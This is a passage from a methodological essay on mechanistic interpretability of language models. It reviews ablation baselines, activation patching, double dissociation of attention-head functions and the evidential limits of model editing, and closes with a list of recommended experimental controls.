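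|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Output from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean output | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

So most of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing. Zeroing also ranked the components quite differently from the reference, so it can make the wrong heads look important as well as exaggerate how much a head matters.

The best constant can instead understate a head's importance. A constant fitted to prompts for one task contains no information about the individual prompt, but it may still contain information about the task. Yin and Steinhardt could find function-vector heads because a head's average output can make a model perform a task that its prompt no longer demonstrates. Replacing such a head's output with a constant fitted to the same task could therefore make the head look dispensable. For in-context learning,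 a constant fitted to a mixture of tasks would be a fairer test.

### Noise and windows of layers

Noise can disrupt more than the information under study. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted prompts by adding noise to the embeddings of a key phrase or by replacing the phrase with a similar one, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". They then restored the original outputs of five neighboring MLP blocks at a time in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. After noise, restoring the blocks around layer 16 recovered much more of the answer than restoring others, but this peak almost disappeared when the phrase was replaced instead. Depending on how many neighboring blocks were restored at once, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

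The name task in GPT-2 Small suggests why. The name movers normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After a swap reversed the two names' roles, they attended in the same way to the name that was now right. After noise, they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21 of their attention. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers brought back the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where suitable word pairs exist, but they don't dismiss results from noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps produced the sharper peak.

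The result also depends on which word researchers corrupt. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted the repeated name, but almost every method found all of them when they corrupted the other two names instead.

Windows can also exaggerate a peak because restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one alone. Zhang and Nanda compared the two for MLP blocks in windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, and the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum, respectively. Restoring layers together also keeps corrupted information from re-entering between them, which restoring a single layer cannot do.

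Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, report a more extreme case. Their main model, the 32-layer LLaDA-8B, fills in masked words and can attend in both directions. They hid the subject of a factual statement and restored ten layers at a time. Recovery peaked at layers 0–8 and 18–25. When they restored single layers, only attention in layer 0 had a large effect, about 0.23 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. No single MLP block exceeded about 0.03. They conclude that the late peak is an artifact of summing many small contributions.

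The single-layer test does not establish this by itself, because the early MLP blocks would also fail it. Each contributes at most about 0.03, but restoring those in layers 1–8 together recovers 0.781, and adding attention in layer 0 raises this to 0.943. Blocks with small individual effects can therefore perform a function together. Guo and colleagues rely on further analyses to argue that the late layers pass the fact along rather than look it up again. He and colleagues found both groups of reading layers in Qwen3-8B using windows of at least eight layers, so either group could consist of many layers that each contribute a little.

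### Damage to language in general

Some models lose accuracy when almost any heads are ablated. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) assigned heads roles in solving logic problems, such as retrieving facts, and replaced the outputs of 8 to 64 heads per role with averages. In Qwen3 models, this lowered accuracy much more than replacing the outputs of random heads with no assigned role. In Mistral, accuracy fell sharply in both cases, so without the comparison to random heads, the experiment would have seemed to confirm the assigned roles in Mistral too.

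The type of error can also reveal general damage. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* masked retrieval heads in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested them in several languages. In Swahili, which the models handled poorly even before masking, the main failure was incoherent text. From the score alone, this would have looked like failed retrieval.

Bick and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on LAMBADA, in which a model must use the wider passage to predict its last word. Disabling the 20 heads that mattered most for dictionary lookups doubled the model's perplexity, from 3.4 to 6.8. This might reflect a loss of retrieval, since the missing word often appears earlier in the passage, or a more general impairment. Measuring perplexity on text that the model can predict from the last few words would help distinguish the two.

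Random heads are a weak control if most heads do little on any test. If ablating the chosen heads does more damage than ablating random ones, the chosen heads matter, but the comparison doesn't show what they do. For a stricter control, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* used heads that raise the answer's logit by reading text outside the needle.

### Double dissociation

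Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries. If a patient understands speech but can't speak fluently, production and comprehension may depend on different parts of the brain, or production may simply be harder, so that any moderate injury affects it first. A second patient who speaks fluently but can't understand speech rules out the second explanation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example of such a double dissociation, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

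Much of the evidence on retrieval heads is a single dissociation, meaning that ablating the heads harms retrieval but not some other task. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* gives each set of heads a dissociation score, which reaches 1 if ablating them destroys retrieval without harming factual recall or arithmetic. In all six models, the heads selected by the paper's method scored higher than those selected by three other methods. But finding an indirect clue in a long text is harder than naming the country a city is in, and the score does not correct for this difference in difficulty.

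A double dissociation does not prove that a system has separate modules either. McClelland and Lupyan (2003) describe a single network that forms the past tense of both regular and irregular verbs. Deleting connections mainly impairs irregular verbs, while a hearing deficit that obscures the regular ending mainly impairs regular ones. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematically damaging a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations in a modular system will typically not reveal its modules. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater also rejects double dissociation as a general rule for finding modules, but argues that even a single dissociation is valuable if it rules out a whole class of theories.

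In language models, removing overlapping sets of attention heads can produce opposite symptoms. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal makes a model answer like a patient with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. Across 13 pairs, each made up of a Broca's set and a Wernicke's set from the same model and task, the two sets shared a median of 54% of their heads. An experimenter who saw only the symptoms might have inferred two separate circuits.

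### Knowledge and multiple choice in Llama 3.1 8B

Bick and colleagues' experiments come close to a double dissociation. Removing the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores on knowledge tests but hardly affected its MMLU score. Removing one head from the shortened model then lowered its MMLU score but hardly affected its scores on knowledge tests.

| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | Knowledge tests |
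|---|---|---|
| Intact | 68.1 | 68.5 |
| Top 14 layers removed, one head kept in each of the next two | 66.3 | 39.1 |
| The same, also without head 22 of layer 16 | 24.4 | 39.2 |
| All layers kept, 20 retrieval heads disabled | 38.1 | 64.8 |

The third row is weak evidence for the second half of the dissociation, because the shortened model's knowledge score was already close to the 33 expected from guessing. The last row avoids this problem because it comes from the full-depth model. The model without its upper layers kept 96% of its advantage over guessing on MMLU but only 16% on the knowledge tests. The full-depth model with 20 heads disabled kept 30% on MMLU and 89% on the knowledge tests. Neither test is simply more sensitive to damage than the other, so the two must depend on partly different components.

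The tests also differ in answer format, which made a large difference on ARC-Challenge, so these figures do not show that some components handle retrieval and others knowledge. Asking the shortened model the same questions in both formats would show how much of the pattern comes from the format.

The last row also does not show what the 20 heads do. Bick and colleagues chose them by removing one head at a time and measuring the damage to dictionary lookups with 20 pairs. Removing a head in layer 12 did the most damage, followed by one in layer 8. Neither the gather head in layer 16 nor the aggregate head in layer 17 was among the top 50, although removing the aggregate head had caused a clear loss in a separate test. The ranking therefore depends on how the test is set up, and many of the heads near the top may prepare a lookup that other heads perform.

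### Has anyone separated retrieval from reasoning?

Disabling the same 20 heads does not separate retrieval from reasoning. It lowered Llama's score by 66% on the math benchmark GSM8K and by 35% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks, but by only 12%, from 90.8 to 79.5, on SWDE, which requires extracting facts from web pages. Heads chosen for their role in retrieval mattered more for math than for a direct test of retrieval. In the hybrid model Zamba2-7B, disabling ten such heads lowered the GSM8K score from 60.5 to 40.1 but the MMLU score only from 65.1 to 63.0.

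Writing out a solution also requires retrieval, which explains part of this. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* found that with 50 or more heads masked, most of the damage came from missing information that disrupted the chain of thought. An experiment meant to harm retrieval and spare reasoning therefore needs a reasoning test with very little to look up.

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* comes closest to a full double dissociation with reasoning:

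| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random set of equal size | −2% | −2% |

Here, however, recall means remembering facts from training, so the result says nothing about retrieval from a prompt.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) is closer in subject but does not compare layers. It gave models a color and a rule for drawing a conclusion from it. In Qwen2.5-3B, changing one set of directions in the internal vectors changed the reported color but not the conclusion, and changing another set did the opposite. The two were less separate in Falcon3, where changing the directions for reporting also changed the conclusion in 49% of cases. Pythia 2.8B could not apply the rule, so its results were uninformative.

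Other comparisons provide only half of the evidence needed. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) found that masking heads associated with retrieval or factual recall clearly impaired those functions, but masking heads associated with calculation or inference impaired those functions less. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing heads that combine information impairs reasoning sooner than removing heads that preserve it. To provide the other half, it would also have to show that some other ability depends more on the heads that preserve information.

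Separate studies may already contain both halves of a double dissociation. In Qwen3-8B, ablating heads that retrieve by meaning ruined retrieval but spared short sums. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing single layers near the middle impaired short sums in Shrestha and colleagues' test but not key-value retrieval in Song and colleagues' test. To show a double dissociation, someone would have to perform both ablations on one model, using tests of similar difficulty with answers of similar length, and a key-value dictionary large enough to reveal a partial loss of retrieval.

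### Objections from a microprocessor and from editing

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers fully understand. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari console and removed one transistor at a time, checking whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing some of the rest stopped only one.

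Two components can form a double dissociation without either being specialized for a task. One transistor could be needed only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, because each belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that one game needs and the other does not. Layer 23 of Qwen2.5 7B may be a similar case, since it looked specialized for math but also helped the model close brackets in programs.

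Jonas and Kording note that removing transistors would have told them more if the processor had repeated a single operation instead of running a game, which uses many functions at once. Key-value retrieval and one-token sums are closer to a single repeated operation than whole exams are. Jonas and Kording also mention a stricter standard, which is to describe a part accurately enough that an artificial component could replace it. Zeng and colleagues met this standard for retrieval, but not for ordinary text, when they replaced the first three layers of Qwen3.5-9B with a linear map.

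A second objection is that locating a fact in a model may not help in choosing which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to find where the 28-layer GPT-J represents each of 652 facts. They then rewrote the facts by changing the weights of one MLP block with an editing method called ROME. The correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 in the sixth layer and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

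Tracing explains little of the variation in ROME's success rate partly because there is little variation to explain. The rate averaged 99% in the sixth layer and more than 96% in every other layer except the last. But tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2%.

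They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information as it processes a prompt, while editing shows where an experimenter can change the output. Information accumulates over many layers, so a strong change in one layer may override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is a defense of tracing, but it also means that a successful edit to a layer does not confirm that the fact is stored there.

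Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make that point with attention heads. They selected the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads whose outputs best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a simple "truthful" direction to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and worked much better than doing the same to random heads. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the change for each set, 16 random heads often worked as well as the selected ones and nearly as well as retraining the whole model. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were enough by themselves. The first result is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the 16 selected heads represent truthfulness.

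The same doubt applies to the directions in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, because the researchers trained each set to produce the effect they then measured. It applies less to transplants, which insert a vector the model itself computed on another prompt. In Qwen3.5-9B, transplants from the address layers redirected the answer, and this is good evidence of location because transplants from other layers failed. ROME succeeded in almost every layer, so its success in one layer is weak evidence of what that layer does.

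### Controls that would support a claim of function

- Compare the ablated heads with random heads from the same layers, and select the heads on different prompts from those used to test them. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* does both.
- Run tests that should not need the function, with similar difficulty and answer length, and measure perplexity on ordinary text. Ideally, find a second ablation with the opposite pattern of damage.
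- Test sufficiency as well as necessity, by keeping only the proposed components or by transplanting their output and predicting the new answer in advance.
- Use several replacement values, such as a mean and the output from a matched prompt. Ahmad and colleagues show that standard replacements can differ greatly in how strongly they change the signal. If the experiment uses windows, also test single layers and several widths.
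- Measure the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, as Zhang and Nanda recommend. Probability can hide heads that work against an answer. In one of their tests, the right name's probability was already down to 0.03, so it could hardly fall further.
- Repeat the experiment with short and long prompts and in several model families. The heads that qualify as retrieval heads change with the length of the text, and the random control that supported the logic study's claims for Qwen3 undermined them for Mistral.
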